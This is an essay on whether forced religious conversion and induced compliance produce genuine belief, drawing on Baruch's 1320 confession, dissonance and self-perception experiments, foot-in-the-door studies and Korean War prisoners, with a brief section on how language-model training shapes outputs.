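# Does Coerced Compliance Turn into Genuine Belief?

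## What does it mean for forced compliance to become belief?

Forced conversion is the use of threats to make people take up a religion or an ideology. Rulers, churches, armies and mobs have practised it on single people and on whole nations. A threat directly produces outward conduct, such as a baptism, an oath or a signed confession. Some of the people who give in later come to hold the creed sincerely, and their descendants do so more often. Historians, psychologists and philosophers have each studied part of how this happens. AI researchers have a related problem. They train language models by rewarding what the models write, and they want to know what else the training changes.

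Baruch, a Jewish scholar from Germany, went through such a conversion in Toulouse. The *Introduction* (2009) to a Cambridge University Press history dates it to 15 June 1320. The Shepherds, bands of country people on a self-declared crusade, had been killing Jews across the region, and a crowd joined them in storming the Jewish quarter. They dragged Baruch from his study and offered him baptism or death. According to the *Confession of Baruch, once a Jew, then baptized and now returned*, the record of his later interrogation, he stalled by asking for a friar who was his friend as godfather, waiting for his sons to appear, and then asking for the city's sub-deputy, because another friend served in that official's retinue. When he went to the font, the clerics told him to assure the priest that he came in good faith, and he did, "although I thought just the opposite." He was baptized John.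 Shortly afterwards, a man armed to protect the Jews took him aside and asked whether he wished to be a good Jew, and he said yes.

The answer seems easy for the first day, but harder for what followed. By July Baruch was living as a Jew in Pamiers, where the bishop, Jacques Fournier, arrested him as a relapsed convert. Baruch told the court that he wished to stay a Jew. Fournier warned him that he would be tried as an impenitent heretic if he persisted, and offered to prove Christianity to him from the Hebrew scriptures. After weeks of disputation Baruch conceded the Trinity and the rest of the creed. He held to this for about fifteen days, then went back to his books, found verses that seemed to rule out the Trinity, and doubted. On 25 September he abjured Judaism before a large audience and declared that scripture had persuaded him, not fear of death or prison. The *Introduction* instead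 describes him as having publicly resigned himself to life as a Christian.

Nobody knows what he believed thirty years later. The record of his sentence is lost, and historians have found no later trace of him or of the sons he waited for. If he had grandchildren who grew up in the family of a Christian named John, they may well have been sincere Christians who had never felt any pressure.

### Profession, acceptance and belief

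At the font, Baruch professed a belief, meaning that he said and enacted it in public. Profession is the same act whether or not the person means it. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude of regarding something as true. William Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith* describes this attitude as a bundle of dispositions. Someone who believes a claim tends to say yes when asked about it, to feel that it is so when considering it, to believe what seems to follow from it, to use it as a premise, to be surprised if it turns out false, and to act in ways that would make sense if it were true. Other things can block these tendencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps the opinion private.

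Acceptance, a notion Alston adapts from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, lies between profession and belief. To accept a claim is to adopt a policy of relying on it in reasoning and action, whether or not it feels true. Alston's example is the captain of a football defence who has to guess the other side's next play. He lines up his team for the play he judges most likely, without feeling sure that it is coming. Acceptance brings with it every disposition listed above except the feeling that the claim is true.

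People can also choose, within limits, what to accept, but they can influence their beliefs only indirectly, for instance by choosing which arguments to read. Alston says that if he tried to make himself believe on the spot that Salem is the capital of Massachusetts, he would not know how to do it.

In a forced conversion, a ruler can order people to profess a faith and press them to accept it, since a person can decide to do both, but no one can obey an order to believe. A convert who has settled into acceptance will still answer questions, draw conclusions and run a household much as a believer would, but will lack an inner sense that outsiders cannot observe. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that a person may reasonably accept a claim in one context and not in another, and that this differs from mere pretence. On that view, a convert could reason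 as a Catholic in the law court and as something else at home, without exactly lying in either place.

Alston was writing about Christians who choose to commit themselves despite lacking certainty, rather than people who are forced to. Unlike Cohen, he doesn't think belief is only an inner feeling, and he allows that it comes in degrees. If he is right, there may be no date on which a forced convert's acceptance becomes belief. The convert could acquire the dispositions of a believer one at a time, with the feeling coming last and only faintly.

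### What makes a change last

Psychologists have also asked which changes of attitude last. In a 1953 experiment, the American social psychologist Herbert Kelman had seventh-grade pupils hear a talk about comic books that went against their own views, then write essays on the subject. He pressed one group hard to agree with the speaker, offering an attractive and certain reward, and left another group much freer. The first group's essays agreed more with the speaker, but questionnaires before and after showed that the freer group changed its attitudes more. This held even for pupils whose essays had disagreed with the speaker.

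Public conformity and private change therefore seemed to be different processes. But Kelman found that this two-way split could not account for religious "true believers" or prisoners then described as brainwashed. Their beliefs had really changed, yet the new beliefs depended heavily on outside support. So Kelman distinguished three processes in *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958), which he looks back on and defines in *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006).

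Compliance means going along to gain a reward or approval, or to escape punishment or disapproval. The behaviour tends to appear only when the person with power can observe it, directly or indirectly. Identification means adopting a view to maintain a relationship that is part of how one sees oneself, such as disciple to teacher or member to group. The behaviour needs no observer, but it appears only while that relationship is on the person's mind. Internalization means adopting a view because it fits one's own values. The behaviour appears whenever those values are relevant, though other pressures can still override them. Kelman adds that internalized views tend to be more flexible and idiosyncratic, because they mix with the person's other beliefs. On this account, a convert who recites the catechism word for word may be less convinced than one who has unusual opinions about it.

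The 1958 experiment tested the scheme on Black college freshmen, who heard one of four taped interviews on an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 school segregation ruling. One speaker seemed to have power over rewards and punishments, another seemed attractive, a third seemed credible, and the fourth, for comparison, seemed none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one with the speaker watching and on their minds, one with the speaker on their minds but not watching, and one with neither. Agreement with the powerful speaker depended on the speaker watching. Agreement with the attractive speaker depended on the speaker being on the students' minds, and agreement with the credible speaker depended on neither.

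The experiment is decent evidence that the three processes differ, at least when students with very little to lose listen to a recorded speaker. It doesn't show that one process turns into another, because nobody in it moved from compliance to internalization. If anything, Kelman's scheme suggests that this move would be hard. In it, people comply when someone controls their rewards and narrows their choices, but they internalize a view when they find its source credible, and a persecutor is badly placed to be believed at first.

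Bishop Fournier used both threat and argument. He could try Baruch for heresy, but he also argued, as Baruch had asked, from the only texts Baruch trusted. If Baruch did come to believe, under Kelman's scheme the arguments would count as the cause, while the threat kept him in the room to hear them.

### How a population becomes sincere

A whole population can become sincere in three distinct ways. Individuals can change their minds, which is the case discussed so far. Dissenters can leave or die, so believers make up a larger share of those who remain. Children can also grow up with the new view and never experience it as imposed.

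The last two can produce nearly all of the shift in belief without the first. Suppose a ruler imposes a creed on a town of 1,000 adults, 100 of whom already believe it. In the first years, 200 of the other 900 flee or die for refusing. The remaining 700 conform outwardly but never change their minds. Each adult still in the town has one child who grows up and stays there. The children of believers all believe. Among the children of conformers, 70 percent pick up the new creed from school, church and their parents' caution, while 30 percent learn the old faith at home and hide it.

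| Adults in the town | Believers | Non-believers | Share who believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of the decree | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After flight and deaths | 100 | 700 | 12.5% |
| The children's generation | 590 | 210 | 74% |
| The grandchildren's generation | 737 | 63 | 92% |
| The great-grandchildren's generation | 781 | 19 | 98% |

A chronicler who saw the town at the start and at the end could truthfully write that the town had come to believe what force imposed on it, yet no adult was ever converted in the sense that interested Bishop Fournier. The number of non-believers after *n* generations is 700 × 0.3ⁿ, so the result depends almost entirely on the share of families who pass on the old faith, which economists have modelled formally. If they succeed with 70 percent of their children instead of 30, then 240 of the 800 great-grandchildren, or 30 percent, still hold it. Flight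 and death make almost no difference to the final share here, but they probably would in a real town, since the people who leave rather than conform are likely to be the ones who would have taught their children most stubbornly.

Pope Gregory knew about the third route and planned for it. In the 590s, in *To Cyprian, Deacon*, he told the manager of the Church's Sicilian estates to offer Jewish tenants lower rents if they converted: a third off for a tenant who owed one gold coin, and one coin off for a tenant who owed three or four. He expected the parents to convert with little faith, but wrote that their children would have more, and "thus we gain either them or their children." The offer was a bribe rather than a threat, but in Kelman's terms it still aimed at compliance.

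Around 1300 the theologian John Duns Scotus went further and defended forced baptism outright. The usual objection was that forced converts would fall away and bring scandal on the faith. According to *A real reason to blame Scotus the case of forcible baptism* (2011), Scotus replied that even if they did, their descendants three or four generations on would believe freely. His prediction fits the arithmetic above rather well, but he offered it as something like a thought-experiment, and it assumes that the Church controls how the children grow up. Church councils had seen that difficulty long before. In *Reason in the History of Persecution*, the historian Elsa Marmursztejn (2012) quotes a rule of the Fourth Council of Toledo, in 633, that Jews' sons and daughters should go to monasteries or to God-fearing Christian households. She concludes that forced baptism did not change converts' inner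 rejection of Christianity, and that it had practical results only with children whom the authorities took from their parents.

Baruch also seems to have understood the role of time. When asked whether a Jew should die rather than convert, he said it depended on who was making the threat. A mob's fury passes, and the convert can then repent and return to Judaism. But if the prince gave the order, Baruch said, the Jew should choose death, because a prince's order lasts a long time.

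### How anyone could tell

The Almohad caliph Abu Yusuf al-Mansur, who ruled from 1184 to 1198, could not tell whether his many forced converts to Islam were sincere. *Epilogue* (Nirenberg, 2020) quotes a chronicle of 1224 in which he says that he would let them marry into Muslim families if he were sure they were true Muslims, and would kill the men and enslave the children if he were sure they were infidels. Because he was sure of neither, he placed special restrictions on them and their descendants. Christian inquisitors were less willing to accept such uncertainty, and developed methods of questioning, genealogy and torture to infer belief from behaviour. Later historians have used gentler methods but mostly the same four kinds of evidence.

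The most natural test is what people do once the coercion ends. In 1096 crusaders attacked Jewish communities in the Rhineland and elsewhere, and many Jews accepted baptism to save their lives. The following year Emperor Henry IV allowed them to return to Judaism, and many did. Their compliance seems not to have become belief. But often the coercion has not really ended. Church law held that forced baptism was wrong but binding, so Baruch was still under pressure after the mob had gone, because returning to Judaism was a crime. Someone may also stay in the new faith without believing in it, because they have married into it or have no old community left to rejoin. Someone who leaves may have believed for a while, as Baruch said he had. And where coercion ends very late, as it did in the Habsburg lands with the Toleration Patent of 1781, the test can only be applied to descendants of the people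 whom the state first compelled.

Even private speech and writing usually have some audience, though they seem more reliable than public statements because there is no official audience to please. Baruch whispered his yes to a man who was guarding Jews, and with him that was also the safe answer. On the road, the next armed crowd asked Baruch whether he was a Jew, and he said no. When he learned that the local bailiff's men were there, he judged it safe and said yes. His private statements were probably true, but they depended on the listener about as much as his public ones did. People who hide a belief well also leave no letters about it, so the surviving private evidence over-represents people who were careless or got caught.

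A convert who gives something up for the new creed provides stronger evidence of belief than one who profits from it. Gregory's tenants had their rent cut, so their conversions proved nothing. The convert must actually make the sacrifice, because a declared willingness to make it is not enough. In July Baruch said he would rather die than leave Judaism, and by late September he had left it. A convert under suspicion may also make sacrifices to look loyal, which is still compliance. Baruch's abjuration bound him to hunt down heretics and have them arrested, and anyone who saw him doing it would have had trouble telling zeal from obedience. Sacrifice for a group may show only identification with it, not belief in its creed. The test also misses most sincere believers, because no one ever asks them to give anything up.

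What parents teach their children is an unreliable sign of what the parents believe, even though it seems hard to fake for twenty years. A child can give a family away, so parents who keep the old faith have good reason to bring the child up in the new one and keep quiet about their own. Some convinced converts also go on teaching old customs because that is how the family cooks or mourns. Where priests or schools do the teaching, or the state has taken the children, what the children learn is no evidence of what their parents believe.

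### Who wrote it down

All four kinds of evidence come to us through people with a stake in the answer. The bishop's own notary wrote Baruch's confession. Baruch did not fully understand the local language, and the text was read aloud and explained to him. The declaration that fear had played no part in his conversion addresses, item by item, the objections a lawyer would raise, and Marmursztejn describes the disputation behind it as a forced debate under an explicit threat of death. The notary's dates also conflict. He allots nearly two weeks to the Trinity, about eight days to the nature of the Messiah, more than three weeks to whether the Messiah had come, and then about fifteen days to belief, some eight weeks in all. Yet only thirty-three days separate the hearing of 14 July, before the debates began, from that of 16 August, when Baruch was already explaining his doubts, so somebody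 tidied the story or got a date wrong.

Persecutors' records are biased in different directions. A missionary reporting to superiors wants to count converts, while an inquisitor looking for relapsed converts has reason to see them everywhere, so their records can disagree about whether the same village's converts were sincere.

Descendants have their own motives when they describe a forced conversion. Three Hebrew chronicles from the first half of the twelfth century tell of the Jews of 1096 who killed their children and themselves rather than accept baptism. According to Marmursztejn, the historian Jeremy Cohen thinks these accounts reveal less about the martyrs than about the survivors, many of whom had accepted baptism and then returned to Judaism, and who wanted to strengthen later generations against conversion. Another historian, Kenneth Stow, suspects that there were more conversions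 and fewer martyrs than the chronicles record. Others, including Robert Chazan, put more trust in the chronicles as a record of events. Descendants who grew up in the imposed faith and are proud of it are tempted instead to remember their ancestors as willing converts. Testimony is most useful when it goes against the writer's interest, as when Salomon bar Samson, one of the Hebrew chroniclers, concedes that all the Jews of Ratisbon underwent baptism.

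### What training changes in a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. The result depends on billions of numbers called weights. To set them, developers run the program on enormous amounts of text. The program predicts each next piece, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the correct piece more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers politely or refuses a dangerous request. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a person or another program scores them, and the algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. An instruction typed into a conversation doesn't change the weights. Both kinds of training do, so they can affect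 how the model responds even to text quite unlike the training examples. Developers don't write goals into the weights by hand, and no method can yet reliably identify a goal from them. The scores are given to the model's output, which is its nearest equivalent to a person saying what they believe. A model trained this way to refuse a request may refuse it everywhere, or only where the text resembles the situations in which its refusals scored well.

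## Does arguing for a view you reject change your mind?

Baruch said the opposite of what he thought when he assured the priest at the font that he came in good faith. Social psychologists have a standard method for studying a much milder version of this, in which they get people to speak or write against their own opinion and then measure that opinion. They call the method induced compliance, or forced compliance in older papers, although the experimenters don't threaten anyone.

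The best-known experiment of this kind took place at Stanford University. It was based on the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957. According to the theory, people feel discomfort when their actions conflict with their beliefs, and may change their beliefs to relieve it. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) tested one of the theory's odder predictions, that a small bribe changes people's minds more than a large one.

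### A dull hour and a small lie

Seventy-one male students from an introductory psychology course took part in what the sign-up sheet described as a study of "Measures of Performance". Each student spent half an hour putting 12 spools onto a tray with one hand, emptying the tray and filling it again. He spent another half hour giving 48 square pegs a quarter turn, one after another, and then starting over. The tasks were meant only to bore him, but the experimenter sat beside him with a stopwatch and took notes so that he would think they were the experiment.

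The experimenter then falsely explained that he was comparing two groups. Students in one came in knowing nothing about the tasks, while students in the other first met someone who had supposedly just finished and who described the tasks as fun. He told the control group nothing more. With the others, he became hesitant and embarrassed, and said that the man who usually played this part had phoned to say he couldn't come and that the next student was already waiting. He offered some students one dollar and others twenty to stand in and to stay on call in case it happened again.

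Each student went next door and told a young woman that the tasks had been enjoyable. The woman, who was working for the experimenters, replied that a friend had found the experiment boring and advised her to get out of it. Most of the students assured her that it was really very interesting.

Afterwards each student saw an interviewer who seemed unconnected to the experiment. In the first week of the course, the instructor had announced that the department was interviewing students about the experiments they took part in, and had urged them to be honest. The interviewer, who didn't know the student's group, asked for ratings from −5 to +5.

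| Group (20 students each) | How enjoyable were the tasks? | Would you take part in something similar? |
|---|---|---|
| Told no lie | −0.45 | −0.62 |
| Lied for $20 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Lied for $1 | +1.35 | +1.20 |

The one-dollar group's enjoyment ratings differed from those of both other groups by more than chance would easily explain, while the twenty-dollar group's ratings barely differed from those of the students who had told no lie. The gaps on the second question were about as large, but individual answers varied more, so those results are weaker. The interviewer also asked how much the students had learned about their own abilities. The lie gave them no reason to change that answer, and all three groups answered nearly the same way.

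A rating of +1.35 on a scale that runs to +5 indicates only mild liking for turning pegs. The groups were also small, and Festinger and Carlsmith dropped 11 students from the analysis, seven of the 27 offered one dollar and four of the 24 offered twenty. Most of these were suspicious of the payment or behaved oddly, but five had refused the job or told the woman the truth. Dropping people who won't lie makes the rest look easier to persuade, but it probably explains only a small part of the gap, since there were three such students in one group and two in the other.

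Kelman had also found that a larger reward produced less change, in a study of schoolchildren and comic books. Festinger and Carlsmith thought his data were inconclusive because more pupils complied when the reward was larger, so the compliers in his groups were different kinds of children. Their Stanford study largely avoided this problem because nearly everyone took the job at either payment.

### Why a weaker push should change more

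The student knows that the tasks were dull, and he knows that he told someone they were fun. Taken alone, the first fact would lead anyone to expect him to have said the opposite, so the two are dissonant. But he also knows why he said it. The money fits with having told the lie, and so does the experimenter's awkward request. Festinger and Carlsmith therefore treat the total dissonance as a function of

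D / (D + C)

where D is the weight of everything that clashes with what the person said, and C is the weight of everything that justifies having said it.

As an illustration with made-up weights, suppose the conflict between the lie and the student's opinion has a weight of 4. If a dollar and the experimenter's request together give him a justification with a weight of 1, the ratio is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If twenty dollars and the same request give him a justification with a weight of 12, the ratio falls to 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25. The student can't take back what he said, and he would find it hard to persuade himself that a dollar is a lot of money. But he can decide that the pegs were not so bad, and the more dissonance he feels, the more reason he has to do it.

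Threats count toward C in the formula, just as rewards do. If C rises to 96, to represent a crowd that is ready to kill, the ratio drops to 0.04. A man who speaks under that threat doesn't have to explain to himself why he spoke. The theory therefore predicts that heavy coercion will make people say the words but barely change what they believe.

The theory predicts the most change when the pressure is only just enough, and people differ in how much is enough. A merchant who cares little about religion might convert to avoid a small tax, so for him a death threat is far more justification than he needs. But someone who nearly chose martyrdom gave in to a threat that was barely enough. For that person D is also very large, and if it too is 96, the ratio is 0.5. So the prediction that heavy coercion leaves belief unchanged applies best to people who would have given in to much less pressure.

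People can also relieve the discomfort without changing their opinion. The students could have told themselves that the lie served important science, and those who got one dollar did rate the experiment's scientific value higher, though the difference was weak. Similarly, a convert could decide that staying alive for his sons was worth a false oath, and keep his old faith without much discomfort.

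### Rival explanations

In the 1960s the psychologist Daryl Bem argued that discomfort isn't needed to explain the Stanford result. According to his self-perception theory, people often infer their own attitudes as an outsider would, from what they did and the circumstances. An onlooker who sees a student praise the tasks for twenty dollars concludes that he did it for the money. If the student did it for one dollar, the onlooker concludes that he probably meant it. Bem thought the student draws the same inference about himself. The encyclopedia article *Self perception theory* reports that observers with no access to the participants' inner states could still infer their attitudes correctly. This shows that outsiders can predict the pattern, but not that the students reached their attitudes by the same inference.

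A third explanation, self-persuasion, is older than either theory. In studies published in 1954 and 1956, Irving Janis and Bert King had some people improvise a speech in favour of a view they disagreed with. Others only listened to the speech, or read out a prepared one and concentrated on their delivery. According to Festinger and Carlsmith, the improvisers' private opinions moved furthest towards the speech. Janis and King's explanation was that someone who has to improvise looks for arguments on one side only, rehearses them, and ends up convinced by some of them. The speech itself may not be necessary. People who only expect to argue the other side judge its arguments more fairly than usual, and their opinions shift towards it before they have said anything.

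Self-persuasion may depend on how important the issue is. The later experiment *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change* found that improvising changed attitudes more than passive exposure did only on issues of high importance. Its results gave dissonance theory little support.

One objection is that the one-dollar students may simply have argued harder. Festinger and Carlsmith had secretly recorded the conversations to check this. Two raters, who didn't know how much each student had received, scored the conversations on content, persuasiveness and how long the student stayed on the subject. The twenty-dollar students scored slightly higher on every measure. That is a good answer to the objection, although the recordings captured only what a student said aloud, and he may have kept thinking about it on the way to the interview.

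The three accounts differ in what they require:

| Account | Should feeling free to refuse matter? | Should discomfort matter? | Should inventing arguments matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | Yes, on most versions | Yes | Not in itself |
| Self-perception | Yes | No | Not in itself |
| Self-persuasion | No | No | Yes |

Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tried to distinguish between the first two in 1974 by giving students a pill that did nothing. They told some students it would make them tense, others that it would relax them, and others that it would have no effect. *Self perception theory* reports that students with little choice about the task didn't change their attitudes. Among those who had a choice, the students who expected the pill to make them tense didn't change either. Apparently they blamed their discomfort on the pill and so had no need to revise their opinion. Bem's account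 doesn't obviously explain this, since the pill doesn't change what a person can infer from the essay.

Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977), in *Dissonance and self-perception*, proposed that Bem's self-perception theory applies when people act roughly in line with what they already think, and Festinger's dissonance theory applies when they act against it. Self-perception would therefore explain why a lukewarm churchgoer who attends more often concludes that he must be devout, while dissonance would explain Baruch's case.

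By then Festinger's theory had changed. Greenwald and Ronis (1978) observed in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance* that the original theory had people seeking something like logical consistency, while recent versions had them protecting their self-esteem. A person acting under orders can be inconsistent, but few people think less of themselves for something they had no choice about. If protecting self-esteem drives attitude change, then the freedom to refuse is essential, and many dissonance researchers came to treat it that way.

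### The experiment in 39 laboratories

From the late 1960s, researchers mostly stopped varying how much they paid participants and instead varied whether participants felt they had a choice. In a typical 1983 study by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, students who opposed a campus alcohol ban wrote essays supporting it. The researchers told some students that writing was up to them and simply instructed the others to write. Students who were given a choice changed their views more, and the two groups' averages differed by 2.40 standard deviations (d = 2.40). That is a huge effect, since a typical one in social psychology is somewhere around 0.3 or 0.4, but each group had only ten people.

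*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) repeated a modified version of that study with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The students read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees or, at two laboratories, another unpopular policy. They also learned that a committee already had enough arguments against the policy and now wanted arguments in favour.

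In the low-choice group, the experimenter just told the student to begin. In the high-choice group, the experimenter said taking part was completely voluntary, asked whether the student was willing, and handed over a form to sign. A third group had the same free choice but wrote about other topics that future committees might look into. Everyone had three to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, and rated the policy from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree) right afterwards. At 37 of the laboratories, the students had also rated it at least a week earlier.

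| Group | Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Change from the earlier rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, high choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, low choice | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Neutral essay, high choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Choice made no detectable difference to the students' attitudes. The effect on the final rating was d = −0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.04. Two earlier meta-analyses, which pool many studies, had estimated the effect of induced compliance at 0.81 and 0.51. The new interval is consistent with a tiny effect, but not with one close to those estimates.

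Students who wrote the high-choice essay for the policy ended up more supportive of it than those who wrote a neutral essay, by d = 0.26 on the final rating and d = 0.31 on the change since the earlier one. The difference is about half a point on a nine-point scale, because the students who argued for the policy moved a full point towards it and the neutral writers moved half a point. Even after arguing for higher fees, the average student was still firmly against them, with a rating of around 2.6.

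Both groups that argued for the policy reported feeling more uncomfortable while writing than the neutral writers did, and considerably more conflicted, again with no difference between high and low choice. Among the high-choice students who argued for the policy, those who felt worse supported it less. Dissonance theory would suggest the opposite, since it holds that discomfort drives the change in attitude. Vaidis and colleagues interpret this result cautiously because they asked about feelings after attitudes, and by then a change of mind might already have relieved the discomfort.

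They do think that the discomfort counts against self-perception theory, which has no role for it. That seems a bit hasty, since people can feel uncomfortable while something else changes their minds. The failure to find an effect of choice is a bigger problem for Bem's theory, because an onlooker should learn less about a student's views from an essay the student was told to write than from one the student agreed to write.

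Self-persuasion fits the pattern most easily, because students in both groups had to think up reasons for higher fees, whether or not they felt free. But the experiment can't establish it, because the neutral writers neither contradicted their own opinion nor had to search for arguments against it, so comparing them with the other groups doesn't separate the two effects. A fourth group that copied out someone else's arguments for the policy would have helped, since copying contradicts the student's opinion without requiring any search. Vaidis and colleagues leave self-persuasion open as an explanation. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers is slightly more favorable to dissonance, saying that the essay effect tends to support the theory's core.

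### Did the low-choice students feel free anyway?

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, two dissonance researchers who defended the older findings, objected that the experiment had not really taken choice away, as Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) report in *When Replication Fails*. The low-choice students rated their freedom at 4.44 out of 9, close to the middle of the scale. If they felt moderately free, they may also have felt dissonance and changed their attitudes for the same reason as the other students.

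Sleegers and colleagues agree that the rating was higher than usual, but they found nine earlier studies that were taken as support for the theory even though their low-choice groups had felt even freer. The strength of the objection also depends on how choice works. If more freedom steadily produces more change, the two-point gap in felt freedom should have produced some difference in attitudes. The objection is stronger if freedom only has to pass a threshold and both groups were above it. Researchers have never agreed on which is right.

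Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the same data, but sorted the students by how free they said they had felt instead of by the group the experimenters had put them in. Students who had argued for the policy shifted towards it only if they reported high freedom. Pauer and colleagues conclude that choice matters after all, and that the instructions were a poor way of controlling it.

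This result would be important if it held up, but there are good reasons to doubt it. Sleegers and colleagues point out that it is a correlation from an unplanned analysis. A student who hates higher fees may both feel pushed into the essay and refuse to change their mind, without either causing the other. The reanalysis also found the reverse among the neutral writers, with those who felt freer changing their opinions less, and it is unclear why dissonance theory would predict that. Finally, the students rated their freedom after writing the essay and giving their opinion, so someone who had warmed to the policy might remember the essay as more voluntary than it had seemed at the time.

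Critics also suggested that masks worn during the pandemic, the length of the essays, or a short unrelated task at the start had disrupted the effect. Sleegers and colleagues reply that if a brief filler task can eliminate dissonance, then dissonance should hardly ever occur in ordinary life, where people are nearly always busy with something.

Their strongest argument is that the studies the critics are defending are weak. They collected 104 earlier experiments that used the essay task and varied choice. The median study had 13.5 people per condition and the largest had 70, but a study needs about 86 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of typical size. None of the researchers had registered their plans in advance, which would have made it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards. The pill experiment had ten people per condition, so the best evidence against Bem is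 shaky too. Sleegers and colleagues don't claim to have disproved dissonance theory, and they haven't, since they tested only one of several methods. But one large preregistered study should probably count for more than a hundred small studies that weren't preregistered.

### From a five-minute essay to years of coercion

So performing a view may shift attitudes a little, whether or not the performance feels chosen. This weakens one argument that coercion can't change belief, which is that coerced people have an excuse for what they said and therefore nothing to resolve. But it doesn't show that coercion produces belief, because the low-choice students were instructed by a polite stranger, and the 28 students who declined to write faced no penalty. Nobody has run the experiment with the large values of C for which Festinger's formula predicts no change.

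If self-persuasion is the right explanation, what the coercer demands may matter more than how much pressure he applies. A convert who has to write a defence of the new faith must look for reasons to believe it, whereas one who repeats a formula in Latin doesn't.

The experiment also can't show whether the change lasts. The students gave their opinion moments after they finished writing, when the arguments were fresh, and nobody asked them again a month later. We also can't predict the effect of repeated performances by multiplying the effect of one. If each essay added half a point and the change lasted, about fifteen essays would turn a typical student into a passionate supporter of higher fees, which is hard to believe. Repetition might build conviction, or it might turn the performance into a routine that people get through without thinking.

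An opinion about tuition fees is also easier to change than a religion, which is tied to a person's family, friends, habits and hopes for the dead. Threats cause fear and anger, and can provoke reactance, a resistance that strengthens the forbidden attitude. On the other hand, a regime that coerces people for years usually does much more than extract statements. Unlike an experimenter who assigns a five-minute essay, it can close the old places of worship, ban the books and decide whom people may marry. The effect of real coercion could be much larger than half a point, or it could be in the opposite direction.

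## Do small concessions lead to belief?

The students in the tuition-fee experiment wrote only one essay, but a captor can come back the next day and ask for a little more. According to one popular account of indoctrination, these repeated requests lead people to believe what they are made to say. In this account, each small concession makes a larger one easier, until the person starts to see himself as someone who holds such views and eventually does hold them. Psychologists have tested whether small concessions lead to larger ones much more than whether they lead to belief.

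### A foot in the door

In 1966 the Stanford psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published two experiments on what salespeople call getting a foot in the door. In the first, a caller claiming to represent a consumer group telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked eight questions about the soaps they used. Three days later he called again and asked to send five or six men to spend two hours going through the woman's cupboards and listing what she owned. Of the women who had answered the soap questions, 53 percent agreed, compared with 22 percent of women he had never called before. Of those who had agreed to answer the questions but were never asked them, 33 percent said yes to the visit, as did 28 percent of those who had only listened to a description of the organisation. Each of the four groups had 36 women.

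In the second experiment, a visitor went door to door asking people to put a small sign in their window or sign a petition. The cause was either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later a different visitor asked them to put a huge, badly lettered sign reading "Drive Carefully" on their front lawn.

| First request | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Small sign about safe driving | 76% |
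| Petition about safe driving | 48% |
| Small sign about keeping California beautiful | 48% |
| Petition about keeping California beautiful | 47% |

The last row is odd, because signing a petition about scenery gives nobody a reason to put an ugly road-safety sign in front of their house. Freedman and Fraser suggested that the first request had led people to see themselves as the kind of people who agree to strangers' requests and help good causes. This explanation is close to Bem's self-perception theory, but the experimenters didn't measure anyone's self-image or ask whether people cared more about road safety than before. They measured compliance, by counting how many people agreed to a further request.

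Even if their suggestion is right, it gives the popular account little support. The householders would have learned that they were cooperative, not that the cause was good. A convert who comes to see himself as cooperative may attend more services and recite more prayers without believing the religion's teachings.

Later studies found a weaker effect. James Dillard and colleagues pooled them in *Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984) and found a correlation of only .17 between making the small request first and getting agreement to the large one, even under the best conditions. If half of all the people asked agreed to the large request, that would mean about 58 percent agreed with the small request first and 42 percent without it. The corresponding correlations for Freedman and Fraser's most successful groups are about .32 and .59. The delay between the two requests made no difference,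 which suggests that the cause was more lasting than a passing mood. But the technique only worked for requests that benefit other people, and it also depended on whether the first request came with an incentive. A captor's requests rarely appear to benefit others, and they nearly always come with an incentive.

### Signed statements in the Korean War

Chinese officers used a similar sequence on American and other United Nations prisoners during the Korean War. Edgar Schein, a US Army psychologist, interviewed some of these men on their release in 1953. Global Dashboard's *Coercive persuasion* (2007) summarises the steps he described. The captors encouraged a prisoner to admit that America had faults, then to write and sign a list of them, and then to present the list in a discussion group or radio broadcast. Most of the men collaborated at one time or another by "doing things which seemed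 to them trivial."

The psychologist Robert Cialdini made this sequence famous in his book *Influence*, where he treats it as an example of the foot-in-the-door technique. He argues that a prisoner who knew he had written the list without being tortured would change his view of himself to fit it.

Schein's *Brainwashing* (1960) reports that some American prisoners collaborated with their Chinese captors, but that there was "virtually none" of the ideological conversion the West had feared. Estimates of how many collaborated run from 10 to 70 percent, depending on what counts as collaboration. Some signed peace petitions, and some put propaganda in their letters because the Chinese wouldn't deliver them otherwise. The camp newspaper gave prizes of food for essays, and the most pro-Communist essay always won. Schein attributes most of this behaviour to the need to survive, and to poor judgment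 among men who no longer trusted each other enough to ask for advice.

The captors deliberately created that mistrust. They moved the officers and sergeants to separate camps, recruited informers, and let prisoners know their private conversations had been overheard. They also tried to introduce the public self-criticism that the Chinese Communist Party used on its own members. A man who had spat in the wrong place might have to confess it in front of his company. He usually slipped in enough slang to mock the procedure, but Schein thought it still hurt the others to watch him humiliate himself.

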